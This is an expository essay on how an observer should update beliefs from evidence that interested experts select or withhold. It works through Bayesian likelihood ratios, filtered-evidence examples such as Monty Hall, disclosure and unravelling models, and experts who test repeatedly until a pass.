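# Learning from strategically curated evidence when independent evidence is scarce and costly

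## Observers, experts and the cost of evidence

Voters, patients, regulators and courts all face the problem of learning from strategically curated evidence. They want to know facts they cannot examine, and they depend on reports from people who choose what to test and what to show. Strulovici (2020), in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, calls it *mediated learning* when people learn a fact only through the reports of others. His examples include the net benefits of a vaccine and the correct resolution of a crime. He uses the testing of athletes for banned substances to show how such learning can break down.

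Doping controls typically collect two blood or urine samples, A and B. One laboratory tests sample A. If the result is positive, the agency that stores sample B tests that one too. Each test uses up the sample, so after both tests no direct evidence remains of what the athlete took. The public can test neither sample and has only the two laboratories' reports. Either laboratory may want publicity from catching an athlete, face pressure from a sports body to clear one, or have no stake in the result and so no wish to pay for a test. Strulovici argues that reports from laboratories with such motives have no value, because nobody can contradict the report on B, and the report on A therefore can't be checked against a truthful one. What should a member of the public believe after reading both reports, and would more reports of the same sort help?

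### Selecting results and inventing them

The public here is the *observer*, the person or body that wants to learn a fact but sees only reports about it. The laboratories are *experts*, meaning that they can obtain evidence about the fact and report to the observer. An expert need not be learned or impartial. A drug company with trial data is an expert, and so is a factory that measures its own emissions. Strulovici calls an expert "non-ethical" if its preferences do not depend on the truth, like those of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Economists usually assume that experts are non-ethical and ask what incentives would make them truthful.

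An expert can mislead by *selection* or by *fabrication*. Selection means showing some genuine results and withholding others, as when a laboratory tests a sample five times and reports only the one positive. Fabrication means reporting a result that nobody obtained, such as a positive for a sample the laboratory never tested.

Much of the theory rules out fabrication by assuming *hard evidence*, which an expert can withhold but cannot fake. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) traces the assumption to 1981 papers by Grossman and by Milgrom, in which the informed party can share only the truth but need not share all of it. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) formalizes this by letting an expert who holds evidence *e* send only messages in a set M(*e*), which depends on *e*. For example, an expert with three passes and two failures on some test can hide the failures and look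 exactly like a colleague whose only results are three passes, but she cannot show a fourth pass. If she can fabricate results, the messages she can send no longer depend on the evidence she holds.

This is why the two faults need different remedies. An enforceable rule that experts must show everything they hold would prevent selection but wouldn't stop them from fabricating results. Authenticating each result shown would address fabrication, but it wouldn't reveal what had been left out. In practice, the two faults can be hard to distinguish. Bird and Frug (2026), in *Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence*, list cherry-picking, informal summaries, data cleaning and data fabrication among the manipulations that their general model covers. Data cleaning could be either selection or fabrication, depending on what the cleaner does.

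Hard evidence is only as reliable as its source, however often investigators re-examine it. Strulovici gives the example of a video of a crime, which investigators can watch any number of times without altering it, but which somebody may have faked. DNA can be faked too, because a laboratory can synthesize it to match a chosen profile. It can also mislead when nobody is dishonest. Police in Germany, Austria and France found the DNA of one presumed serial killer, the "Phantom of Heilbronn", at 40 crime scenes over fifteen years. The DNA belonged to a woman who worked in the factory that made the cotton swabs, so retesting the same swabs would have seemed to confirm the killer's existence every time.

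The observer would rather have *independent evidence*, meaning evidence whose selection the interested expert did not control. Statisticians use the word differently. They call two results independent if, given the truth, knowing one does not help predict the other. Evidence can have one property without the other. For example, a company may run a hundred statistically independent trials and still decide which ten the public sees. Strulovici notes that the same laboratory often stores and tests both sample A and sample B, although B looks like an independent check on A.

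### What it costs to obtain, invent and check a result

In Strulovici's model, looking for evidence costs an expert *c*, which may be tiny but is greater than zero. The expert then sends a report, which is free whatever it contains, so an honest report costs *c* more than an invented one. The expert will bear that extra cost only if something later rewards it.

Costs differ in other models. In *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022), the cost of evidence rises with its precision, and the expert may withhold the evidence after paying for it. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) includes a case in which presenting a piece of evidence is costly and fabricating it adds a small further cost. This case suits settings where verification is unreliable and lies are rarely detected.

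The cost of checking a result is separate from both. A mathematical proof may take years to find, but once someone has written it down, any number of readers can check it. Checking sample B destroys it. A full check of a clinical trial may mean running the trial again, which costs as much as obtaining the original result. Largely because of these differences, an observer should worry about fabrication when results are easy to invent but hard to check, and about selection when forgeries are hard to make or easy to spot but results can be freely withheld.

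### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

The observer's belief before a report is the *prior* and the belief after it is the *posterior*. Bayes' rule connects them, and it is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{report})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{report})} = \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}$$

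The middle term is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises the observer's belief in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, shows why the prior also matters. A medical test is positive for 95% of people who have a condition and 5% of people who do not, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 19. If 1% of people have the condition, a positive result moves the odds from 1:99 to 19:99, or a probability of about 16%. If 50% had it, the same result would imply a probability of 95%.

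The standard example is a simpler test. A product is either good or bad, and the observer starts at even odds. A good product passes the test with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.4, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and a failure has a ratio of 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. Starting from 50%, one pass raises the observer's belief that the product is good to 60%, and one failure lowers it to 40%. A pass and a failure cancel exactly, so after any number of honest results only the surplus of passes over failures, *d*, matters. The odds that the product is good are then 1.5 to the power *d*. A surplus of two gives a belief of 69%, four gives 84%, and eight gives 96%.

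The test is deliberately weak. If independent evidence is so costly that the observer can get only three results, she will be only 77% confident even if all three are passes. Any further confidence has to come from experts.

An observer should apply Bayes' rule using the likelihood ratio of the expert's report, which can differ from that of the test result behind it if the expert has a stake in her belief. Suppose she starts at 50% that a product is good, and the expert earns a fee whenever her belief rises above 55% and can invent results for free. If she took "pass" at face value, she would move to 60%, so the expert would announce a pass every time, with or without a test. The announcement would then be equally likely for a good product and a bad one, so its likelihood ratio would be 1 and she should stay at 50%.

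Taking the expert at his word is thus not an *equilibrium*, a situation in which each party does its best given what the others do, and the observer knows this. Ignoring him is an equilibrium, because he gains nothing by changing his report and she gains nothing by starting to believe it. Strulovici uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which every party chooses well at each stage given its beliefs, and the beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. This standard is demanding because it assumes that the observer correctly understands how the expert behaves, which many real readers of reports do not.

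### How fast honest results teach

In the honest benchmark, there is no interested expert, and every result reaches the observer as it comes. Any form of curation can be measured against this case.

It helps to take logarithms, because multiplying odds then becomes adding log-odds. Each pass adds ln 1.5 = 0.405 and each failure subtracts the same amount. If the product is good, passes arrive 60% of the time and failures 40%, so the average gain per result is

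$$0.6 \times \ln 1.5 - 0.4 \times \ln 1.5 = 0.2 \times \ln 1.5 \approx 0.081$$

If the product is bad, the log-odds fall at the same average rate, so in either case they move toward the truth by an average of 0.081 per result. This number is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of results, which measures how different they are and is zero only if they are identical. A belief of 95% means odds of 19:1, or log-odds of 2.94. Dividing 2.94 by 0.081 gives about 36 results. Reaching 99% takes about 57.

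Those are averages, and single runs vary widely. After 36 honest results on a good product, only about half of runs have passed 95%, and roughly one in seven leaves the observer at even odds or worse. The rate is also very sensitive to the quality of the test. If a good product passed 51% of the time and a bad one 49%, the average gain would drop to 0.0008, and reaching 95% would take nearly 3,700 results. An expert who can narrow the apparent gap between good and bad products can therefore greatly slow the observer's learning without stopping it.

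By the *law of large numbers*, the share of passes in a growing run of honest, statistically independent results approaches its true probability, here 0.6 or 0.4. The gap between passes and fails therefore grows without limit, in favour of passes if the probability is 0.6 and of fails if it is 0.4. As it grows, the observer's belief approaches certainty in the truth, which is called *convergence*. Liang proves convergence for a two-state test of this kind and gives a more general theorem, due to the mathematician Joseph Doob. Doob's theorem requires different states of the world to produce different distributions of results, and it doesn't guarantee convergence if the observer initially gave the truth no weight.

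Seeing evidence through other people can slow learning even when they have no conflict of interest and don't lie or hide anything. *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning* (Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz, 2017) studies a line of people who each receive a private signal, see all the earlier choices, and then choose. An outsider who sees only the choices always learns more slowly than one who sees all the signals, whose log-odds would grow at a steady rate, as in the benchmark. When the signals follow a bell curve, the log-odds from choices alone grow very slowly, like the square root of the logarithm of the number of people. Learning slows because each choice reduces a person's evidence to a yes or a no, and because later people tend to follow earlier ones.

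Bird and Frug ask when strategic reporting by an expert with an agenda undermines the law of large numbers and doesn't just slow learning. If the expert decides which results the observer sees, the share of passes among those results may not settle at 0.6 for a good product or at 0.4 for a bad one, and the two shares may not even differ.

### What the observer can expect to believe later

However the evidence is curated, if the observer understands how the reports come about, her present belief must equal the average of her possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Statisticians call a process with this property a martingale. Liang explains that anyone who expects more information to change her mind in a particular direction should ask why she has not changed it already. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) draws the practical consequence that if merely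 thinking about the data to come gives someone cause to adjust her prior, her original model was faulty or incomplete.

The standard test illustrates the rule. An observer whose belief is at 95% expects the next honest result to be a pass with probability 0.59. A pass would raise her belief to 96.6%, and a failure would lower it to 92.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain and the loss cancel, so her expected belief stays at 95%.

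This is consistent with convergence, in which honest results pull belief towards the truth. The observer's belief after one test will average 52% if the product is good and 48% if it is bad. She does not know which it is, so the average she expects is 50%.

If an observer understands the expert, the rule means that he cannot raise the average of her possible beliefs, though he may be able to choose how they spread out, for instance by arranging many small rises and a few steep falls. The rule also makes silence informative. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry on a web forum about reasoning, lists among the rule's consequences that absence of evidence is evidence of absence. If seeing a pass would raise the observer's belief, hearing nothing from an expert who would have shown her a pass must lower it.

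## Updating on a report and on how it was selected

Suppose an observer knows that an expert has run the standard test twenty times and will show her three passes if he has them. He almost certainly will have them, because even a bad product passes at least three of twenty tests 99.6% of the time. If seeing three passes always raised her belief that the product is good from 50% to 77%, she could predict the increase before he reported anything, and her present belief would no longer equal the average of her possible future beliefs. Her likelihood ratio therefore has to be based on the whole event, that an expert who selects results this way showed her three passes, and not on the passes alone.

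Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, explains the rule through a "clever arguer", whose job is to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer says only true things but does not say everything he knows. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds have blue stamps more often than empty ones do. Yudkowsky argues that a buyer should condition on the fact that a speaker following a particular procedure chose to mention the stamp, and not just on the stamp itself. If she considered only the signs themselves, each would be valid evidence for a diamond, so she would have to keep raising her estimate, and an arguer with enough signs to choose from could make her believe anything.

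The second example in Davis (2019), *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, is a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Davis works out what follows from this same report under two procedures. If the reporter would have described those three flips however they landed, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, so the odds become 8:1 and the probability is 89%. If the reporter names every head and nothing else, the other seven flips were tails, so the odds are 1:16 and the probability is 6%.

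### Monty Hall's choice of door

The Monty Hall problem is a simple case in which people go wrong by ignoring the selection rule. A prize is behind one of three doors. A contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens door 2, which is empty. The contestant must then decide whether to switch to door 3.

Suppose a contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 2, which is empty. The host must always open an empty door that she did not pick, and he tosses a coin if he has two to choose from. If the prize is behind door 3, he has to open door 2. If it is behind door 1, he opens door 2 only half the time. He is therefore twice as likely to open door 2 if the prize is behind door 3, so the probability that it is there is now 2/3, and she should switch. Yudkowsky contrasts this host with two others. One opens door 2 whatever is behind it, so finding it empty leaves doors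 1 and 3 equally likely. The other opens a door only when the contestant has picked the prize, so she should stay with door 1.

Hall made the same distinction. According to *The Monty Hall Controversy*, he told the *New York Times* in 1991 that a contestant should switch if the host must always open a door and offer the switch, but "if he has the choice whether to allow a switch or not ...".

Sometimes an observer doesn't need to know every detail of how a report was selected. Suppose the contestant chooses door 1 and the host must open an empty door from the other two, but may prefer one of them. If the prize is behind door 1, he opens door 2 with probability *q*. Once he opens door 2, the probability that the prize is behind door 3 is 1/(1 + *q*), which is at least one half. Switching therefore never lowers the contestant's chance of winning, even if she doesn't know *q*, but she does need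 to know that the host had to open an empty door.

### Three passes out of five, or out of twenty

A good product passes the standard test with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.4. Starting from even odds, three passes that nobody selected raise the odds that the product is good to 1.5³ = 3.375, a probability of 77%.

Now let an expert run five tests in private. He shows three passes whenever he has at least three, and otherwise shows nothing. The probability that he has three passes to show is

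$$P(\text{shows} \mid \text{good}) = 10(0.6^3)(0.4^2) + 5(0.6^4)(0.4) + 0.6^5 = 0.683$$

$$P(\text{shows} \mid \text{bad}) = 10(0.4^3)(0.6^2) + 5(0.4^4)(0.6) + 0.4^5 = 0.317$$

The likelihood ratio is 0.683/0.317 = 2.15, so the observer should believe that the product is good with probability 68%.

If he ran twenty tests, it is easier to calculate how often he would fall short. A bad product gets fewer than three passes with probability

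$$0.6^{20} + 20(0.4)(0.6^{19}) + 190(0.4^2)(0.6^{18}) = 0.0036$$

For a good product the same sum, with 0.4 and 0.6 swapped, is 0.000005. The likelihood ratio is 0.999995/0.9964, or about 1.004, so her belief that the product is good should rise from 50% to 50.1%.

| Tests run | Chance of three passes to show, good product | Same, bad product | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the product is good |
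|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.064 | 3.38 | 77% |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.317 | 2.15 | 68% |
| 10 | 0.988 | 0.833 | 1.19 | 54% |
| 20 | 0.999995 | 0.9964 | 1.004 | 50.1% |

The observer sees the same results in every row, but her conclusion should depend as much on the number of tests she does not see as on those results.

She may not know how many tests the expert ran. If she thinks he was equally likely to have run five or twenty, whatever the quality of the product, she should average the chances before dividing. That gives 0.841/0.657 = 1.28, or a belief of 56%. This is lower than the midpoint of 68% and 50% because an expert who ran twenty tests is more likely to have three passes to show, so seeing three passes makes it more likely that he ran twenty.

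Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, studies the same problem for experts with very large datasets. In Gao's model, an expert with plenty of data about a bad product can drop failures until the remainder looks like the complete but smaller dataset of an expert with a good product. This hurts experts with good products and little data, because the observer suspects them even though they show everything. Imitation is easier when the observer is more uncertain about how much data the expert started with. As that uncertainty vanishes, the observer comes close to learning the truth, because experts in this model can show as much of their data as they like and the observer can draw conclusions from what is missing.

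### When the selection rule can be ignored

*Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2003) examines when an observer can safely update on a report without modelling the reporter. The "naive space" is the set of possible facts, and the "sophisticated space" also includes what the reporter would say in each case. Bayes' rule gives the right answer in the sophisticated space, so the observer can safely use the naive space when the rule gives the same answer in both.

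The answer is a condition called *coarsening at random*, which Heitjan and Rubin introduced in 1991. Treat a report as narrowing the possibilities to some set *U*. The observer may ignore how the speaker chose the report if

$$P(\text{speaker reports } U \mid w) = P(\text{speaker reports } U \mid w') \quad \text{for all } w, w' \text{ in } U$$

In words, among all the possibilities that fit the report, none made the speaker more likely to give it than any other.

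An expert who decides in advance to publish tests 1, 2 and 4, however they turn out, meets the condition that the choice of report does not depend on what the report leaves out. A strategic expert who runs five tests and shows three passes, picking at random if he has more, violates this condition. Suppose he shows passes on tests 1, 2 and 4. If tests 3 and 5 were failures, he had no other three passes to show, so the probability of this report was 1. If exactly one of them was a pass, he had four possible trios and the probability was 1/4. If both were passes, it was 1/10. The report is more probable when the hidden results are bad, which lowers the observer's belief from 77% to 68%.

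Grünwald and Halpern show that the condition is guaranteed to hold, whatever the probabilities, only if no two possible reports can both be true. A truthful speaker then has no choice about what to report. When two reports can both be true, he can choose between them, and the condition is often impossible to meet. In the Monty Hall problem, the host reports "the prize is behind door 1 or 3" by opening door 2, and "the prize is behind door 1 or 2" by opening door 3. Both reports are true if the prize is behind door 1. For the first report to meet the condition, he would always have to open door 2 in that case. But then he would open door 3 only when the prize was behind door 2, so the second report would fail the condition.

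Selection can depend on results and still be harmless, provided it depends only on results that the observer sees. Jaeger (2011), in *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference*, gives the example of a clinic that runs a second medical test only on patients whose first test was positive. A patient with a negative first test has no second result, but its absence reveals nothing more, because the clinic would have skipped the second test whatever it might have shown. The condition can also fail without anyone deliberately selecting the data. Grünwald and Halpern note that patients who drop out of a drug trial may have responded differently from those who stay, in which case the remaining data are misleading.

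How the expert selected his report matters to the observer, who has seen only three of the twenty results. Some Bayesians might object that selection should never matter, because a Bayesian posterior is the same whether someone chose the quantity of interest in advance or picked it after looking at the data. Senn (2008) discusses this paradox, which the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out in 1994. Dawid's argument assumes that the posterior already takes all the data into account, so it applies to the expert, who has seen all twenty results and can ignore his own reasons for showing three, but not to the observer.

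### Trusting too much and trusting too little

An observer can take selected evidence at face value, which in the standard example means answering 77% however many tests the expert ran. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) defines this *naive belief* as what she would think if the expert had disclosed every experiment he conducted. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) proves that such an observer can apply Bayes' rule exactly and make only one false assumption, that what the expert discloses has nothing to do with the truth, so checking her arithmetic would not help her.

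The opposite error is to give selected evidence no weight. Yudkowsky warns against using filtering as an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome argument. He reasons that a reader who already knows the best arguments for her own side can't assume that an opponent's selective case hides more facts in her favour, and that the opponent's true statements still count. Someone new to the subject who has heard only one side has much more reason to be suspicious.

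How wrong it is to ignore a report, or to take it at face value, depends on how hard the report was to produce. If an expert runs twenty tests and shows three passes, ignoring the report leads to almost no error, while taking it at face value leads to a large one. Suppose instead that he shows twelve passes whenever he has at least twelve. A good product gives him that many with probability 0.596 and a bad one with probability 0.057, so the likelihood ratio is 10.5 and the observer should be 91% confident that the product is good. Taking the report at face value would put her at 99%, which is much closer than the 50% she would be left with if she ignored it. The expert is as biased as before, and he hides eight results instead of seventeen. The twelve passes are strong evidence because a bad product rarely produces that many, even when the expert can choose which results to show.

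Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue in *Phantom Evidence* that the weight of a convincing scientific result depends mostly on the denominator of the likelihood ratio, the chance that something equally convincing would appear if the claim were false, because a true claim will usually yield something convincing. In their example, a false claim looks convincing 2% of the time and a true one 90% of the time, so a single attempt has a likelihood ratio of 45. If a researcher makes twenty independent attempts and reports the best, a false claim looks convincing 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33% of the time. The ratio then can't exceed about 3, and polishing the result afterwards adds no evidence.

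An advocate's arguments can be evidence against the claim they support. *Biased information as anti-information* (2012), a set of notes on the website Gwern.net, gives an example in which arguments for a claim have an average quality of 1.05 if it is true and 0.95 if it is false, with a standard deviation of 0.2 either way. An arguer presents his best four, which score between 1.07 and 1.10. At face value they favour the claim by a ratio of about 2.3. But any argument he holds back must be weaker than 1.07, which is more likely if the claim is false, so each one multiplies the ratio by about 0.74. If he had six arguments to choose from, he held back two and the ratio is 1.29, which still favours the claim. If he had ten, the ratio is 0.40, and a listener should doubt the claim more than before.

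*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) distinguishes biased selective reporting from the unbiased kind that any readable paper needs. On one view it describes, a null result from a weak test is only a failure to find something, so omitting it hides little, and omitting a significant result that contradicts the claim is worse. That is reasonable for one null result, but the effect of omitting many can be large. Suppose a test comes out positive 10% of the time if a claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false. One positive doubles the odds that the claim is true. Each null multiplies them by 0.9/0.95, so nineteen nulls multiply them by about 0.36. All twenty results together multiply the odds by about 0.72, which is mild evidence against the claim, but a researcher who reports only the positive makes the evidence appear to support it.

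### When the observer does not know the rule

The reports may not reveal how the expert chose them. Grünwald and Halpern cite a proof by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that, when there are finitely many possible reports, any pattern of reports is compatible with coarsening at random. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) gives a similar result for published statistics. Some forms of selective reporting look exactly like honest reporting of a different set of true effects, so nobody can use the reported results alone to put an upper limit on the damage.

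The observer therefore needs outside information, though it can be rough. If she knows that the expert shows three passes whenever he can, and that he could not have run more than five tests, her belief should lie between 68% and 77%. Davis suggests that people who filter what they say should disclose how, because "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind". This helps if they describe the filter truthfully, but an expert with a stake in the answer may not.

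She can also choose predictions that limit her loss in the worst case. *Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) treats the choice of report as a game against an opponent who wants her predictions to be as bad as possible. In its example, someone rolls a fair die and may say only "1 to 4" or "3 to 6". After hearing "1 to 4", the safest answer under a standard way of scoring predictions is 1/3 each for 1 and 2 and 1/6 each for 3 and 4, rather than the 1/4 each that most people would give. The numbers 3 and 4 get less because a speaker who rolled either could have said "3 to 6" instead. Van Ommen and colleagues acknowledge that real experts rarely aim to be as uninformative as possible, but the method limits her expected loss whatever their aim is. She still needs a list of everything the speaker might have said.

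Abram Demski argues in the LessWrong essay *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) that fully modelling a speaker can be impossible in principle. In the argument, a listener is certain that a speaker says only true things, can learn any computable pattern in what the speaker says, and never gives both a statement and its negation more than 50% probability. The speaker starts listing the theorems of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Eventually the listener becomes more than 50% confident that the speaker will list all of them and nothing else. Because she is certain that the speaker says only true things, she must then give every theorem more than 50% probability, including those not yet listed. Anyone could then sort provable statements from refutable ones by checking whether her probability for each was above or below 50%. Logicians have proved that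 no computer program can do this, so no listener whose beliefs a program could calculate can meet all these requirements.

One reply is that the difficulty comes from asking a limited reasoner to grasp at once everything an endless process will ever produce, and has little to do with honesty or selection. Demski largely accepted this. He had arrived at the result while thinking about filtered evidence, but agreed that it is better understood as a problem for idealized Bayesian reasoning in general.

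Grünwald and Halpern raise a more practical form of the worry, which is that people often can't list what a speaker might have said until he has said it, and may not know the probabilities even when they can. This limits the rule, but it doesn't make it any safer to take a report at face value, since that also assumes a selection rule, and usually a less plausible one. The observer of the standard test only needs to estimate how often the expert would show her three passes if the product were good and how often he would if it were bad. She doesn't have to predict everything he will ever say.

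## Withheld results and tests repeated in private

An expert who knows that the observer will discount his report because he selected the evidence can change what he selects. The observer can anticipate this, so each has to choose with the other in mind. Sometimes this forces the expert to disclose all his results. In other cases he can hide bad results even from an observer who reasons perfectly.

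### Why silence can mean the worst

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. He can't lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale, but he can be vague or say nothing. Suppose he says "at least six". If the box held more, he could have said so and charged more, so buyers conclude that it holds exactly six. If he says nothing, they conclude that it is empty. The seller expects this, so he does best by stating the true number.

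The argument can also be made one step at a time. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* uses the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If at first only those with 3.8 or more show their grades, the silent students average 2.9, so those above 2.9 would look better by showing theirs. Once they do, the remaining silent students average 2.45, and those between 2.45 and 2.9 want to show their grades too. The next average is 2.225. As long as the silent students' grades differ, some are above the group's average, so this process, which economists call *unravelling*, stops only when silence implies a 2.0.

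Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The salesman discloses everything relevant in every equilibrium in which the buyer must draw a conclusion from what she hears and act on it. Without that requirement, there is also an equilibrium in which she ignores him and he tells her nothing useful. Milgrom considers this equilibrium unreasonable because the buyer would be ignoring precise information that she knows to be true, whereas ignoring an expert makes sense if he can freely invent results.

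Unravelling depends on several premises:

- The observer knows that the expert has the evidence. Milgrom notes that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which is a lot to assume.
- The evidence is hard, so the expert can't fake it.
- Disclosure costs him nothing.
- The observer knows which way he wants to move her belief. Otherwise she can't tell which hidden result would be the worst for him.
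- She draws the sceptical conclusion from silence, and he expects her to.

If these premises all hold, a law requiring disclosure would add nothing to a law against lying. Grossman wanted to know when disclosure laws are needed, and they may be needed where one of the premises fails.

Dropping the third premise has a mild effect. Suppose quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the expert wants the observer's estimate to be as high as possible, and disclosure costs him *c*. If every expert below some cutoff *T* stays silent, their average quality is *T*/2. An expert at the cutoff gets *T* − *c* by disclosing and *T*/2 by staying silent, so he is indifferent when *T* = 2*c*. With a cost of 0.1, experts with quality below 0.2 stay silent. The observer can still infer from silence that quality is below 0.2, though not its exact value.

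Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few of the salesman's results. The salesman then shows her the most favourable ones, and she assumes that each of the rest is no better than the worst one she has seen. She isn't fooled, but she no longer learns everything he knows.

### When the expert may have nothing to show

The first premise matters more. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price but not the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors can't be sure the manager has any information. Managers with nothing to report can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass as one of them.

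Suppose again that quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The expert learns it with probability *q* and otherwise learns nothing. If he learns it, he stays silent whenever it is below a cutoff *T*. The observer then hears nothing in two cases. With probability 1 − *q* the expert is uninformed, and quality averages 1/2. With probability *qT* he is informed and hiding, and quality averages *T*/2. An expert exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between revealing *T* and being silent, so the observer's estimate after silence must equal *T*:

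$$\frac{(1-q)\cdot\frac{1}{2} + qT\cdot\frac{T}{2}}{(1-q)+qT} = T$$

Multiplying out gives *qT*² + 2(1 − *q*)*T* − (1 − *q*) = 0, and the positive solution is

$$T = \frac{\sqrt{1-q}}{1+\sqrt{1-q}}$$

Putting this cutoff back into the denominator shows that the total chance of silence is √(1 − *q*).

| Chance that the expert is informed | Cutoff | Chance of silence | Share of silences that hide bad news |
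|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As the expert becomes more certain to be informed, the cutoff falls slowly towards zero, where full unravelling returns. Even if only one expert in a hundred has nothing to report, another nine in a hundred can withhold their results and be mistaken for him.

The observer's estimates are right on average. At *q* = 0.9, she estimates a quality of 0.24 when the expert is silent, which is the true average in those cases. But she makes the same estimate whether the expert is hiding a quality of 0.02 or knows nothing, in which case the average quality is 0.5. Her estimate is therefore too high for the expert who hides a bad result and, on average, too low for the one who has nothing to report.

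Smith thinks the model suits drug companies, whose trials produce verifiable results at times that outsiders can't predict. It suits earnings forecasts less well, because a firm almost always knows something about its own earnings. Smith also cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that managers publish bad forecasts more often than voluntary disclosure models predict. The managers may want a reputation for candour, or fear a lawsuit if they withhold bad news and it comes out later.

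### Trimming a large dataset

An expert with one result can only show it or hide it. In Gao's model, an expert with thousands of results can withhold some of them so that the data on a bad product look like data on a good one.

Suppose an expert has run the standard test 1,500 times on a bad product and got 600 passes and 900 failures. If he deletes 500 failures, he has 600 passes and 400 failures left, which is what 1,000 tests of a good product would produce. He gains nothing by deleting more, since the observer would know that a large dataset with over 60% passes was incomplete.

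To imitate a good product, he needs 1.5 times as much data as an honest expert, because a pass, the outcome that most favours the good product, is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the product is good. Gao proves that in very large datasets this highest ratio is the only feature of the test that affects how well the observer can tell two states apart. In one of Gao's examples, a forecasting algorithm has four possible outcomes, such as predicting rain on a dry day. Its highest ratio is also 1.5, so the extra detail doesn't protect the observer any better than a plain pass or fail.

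The observer can learn something from the size of the dataset. In Gao's example, she starts with a 50% belief that the product is good. She doesn't know how much data the expert has, except that there is a maximum and that middling amounts are most likely. Every dataset she sees has the proportions of a good product. If it is more than two thirds of the maximum size, she can be certain the product is good, because no expert with a bad product has enough data to fake a dataset that large. At half the maximum, her belief is 57%. Below one third, it is 31%, even if the expert has shown her everything.

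She can reach these conclusions only if she has some idea of how much data the expert should have, because she can't tell from the disclosed datasets alone whether the expert left any out.

### Testing until something passes

So far the expert's evidence has been fixed. If he can produce more, he can keep testing until he gets a result he likes.

Suppose anyone who shows one pass on the standard test wins a prize worth *V*. Each test costs *k*, and nobody else sees the failures. An expert who knows his product is good gains 0.6*V* − *k* on average from one more test, and an expert with a bad product gains 0.4*V* − *k*. A failure does not change these averages, so an expert who thinks the first test is worthwhile will keep testing until he passes.

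If *k* is below 0.4*V*, everyone tests until they pass, so the observer learns nothing from a pass. If it is between 0.4*V* and 0.6*V*, the cost deters experts with bad products, and only those with good products test. A pass then proves that the product is good, although an honest pass on the same test would raise her belief from 50% to only 60%. Above 0.6*V*, nobody tests.

When *k* is half of *V*, an expert with a good product needs 1.67 tests on average to provide this proof, so testing costs him about 83% of the prize.

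An observer can rarely set the price of a test, but she may be able to demand more passes. Collecting *n* passes takes an average of *n*/0.6 tests with a good product and *n*/0.4 with a bad one. If each test costs *k* and the prize is *V*, only experts with good products will try when *nk* lies between 0.4*V* and 0.6*V*. If a test costs 1% of the prize, she should ask for between 41 and 59 passes, so an observer with time to read only ten results couldn't separate good products from bad in this way. If the prize doubles, the number of passes she asks for should double too.

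Experts often don't know the truth when they start. In *Strategic Private Experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014) study an expert who begins as uncertain as the decision maker, pays for each test, learns from the results and can hide any of them. They find that if the tests are accurate enough, a sufficiently large number of favourable results can persuade the decision maker. This works because when the truth is against the expert, he fails more often, becomes pessimistic and tends to give up before he has enough favourable results to show.

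The standard test shows how this depends on cost. An expert who starts at even odds and needs one pass has a 50% chance of passing his first test. One failure lowers his chance on the next test to 48%. If a test costs 0.49*V*, he stops after that failure, and a pass is as informative as it would be from an honest tester. If it costs 0.45*V*, he continues until he passes or has failed three times. He then gets a pass 94% of the time if the product is good and 78% if it is bad, so a reported pass should raise the observer's belief that the product is good from 50% to only 54%. If a test costs less than 0.4*V*, he keeps testing until he passes.

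Felgenhauer and Schulte conclude that an expert with more at stake, or with cheaper tests, must show a larger number of favourable results to persuade a decision maker. The same evidence can therefore deserve different weight depending on who presents it. If the decision maker can take in only a limited number of results and the expert has too much at stake, nothing the expert shows can persuade her. They apply this to journals, which have limited space and deal with researchers who badly want to publish. An editor might reasonably insist on a restrictive method that makes favourable results hard to get, even if this keeps out a better new method.

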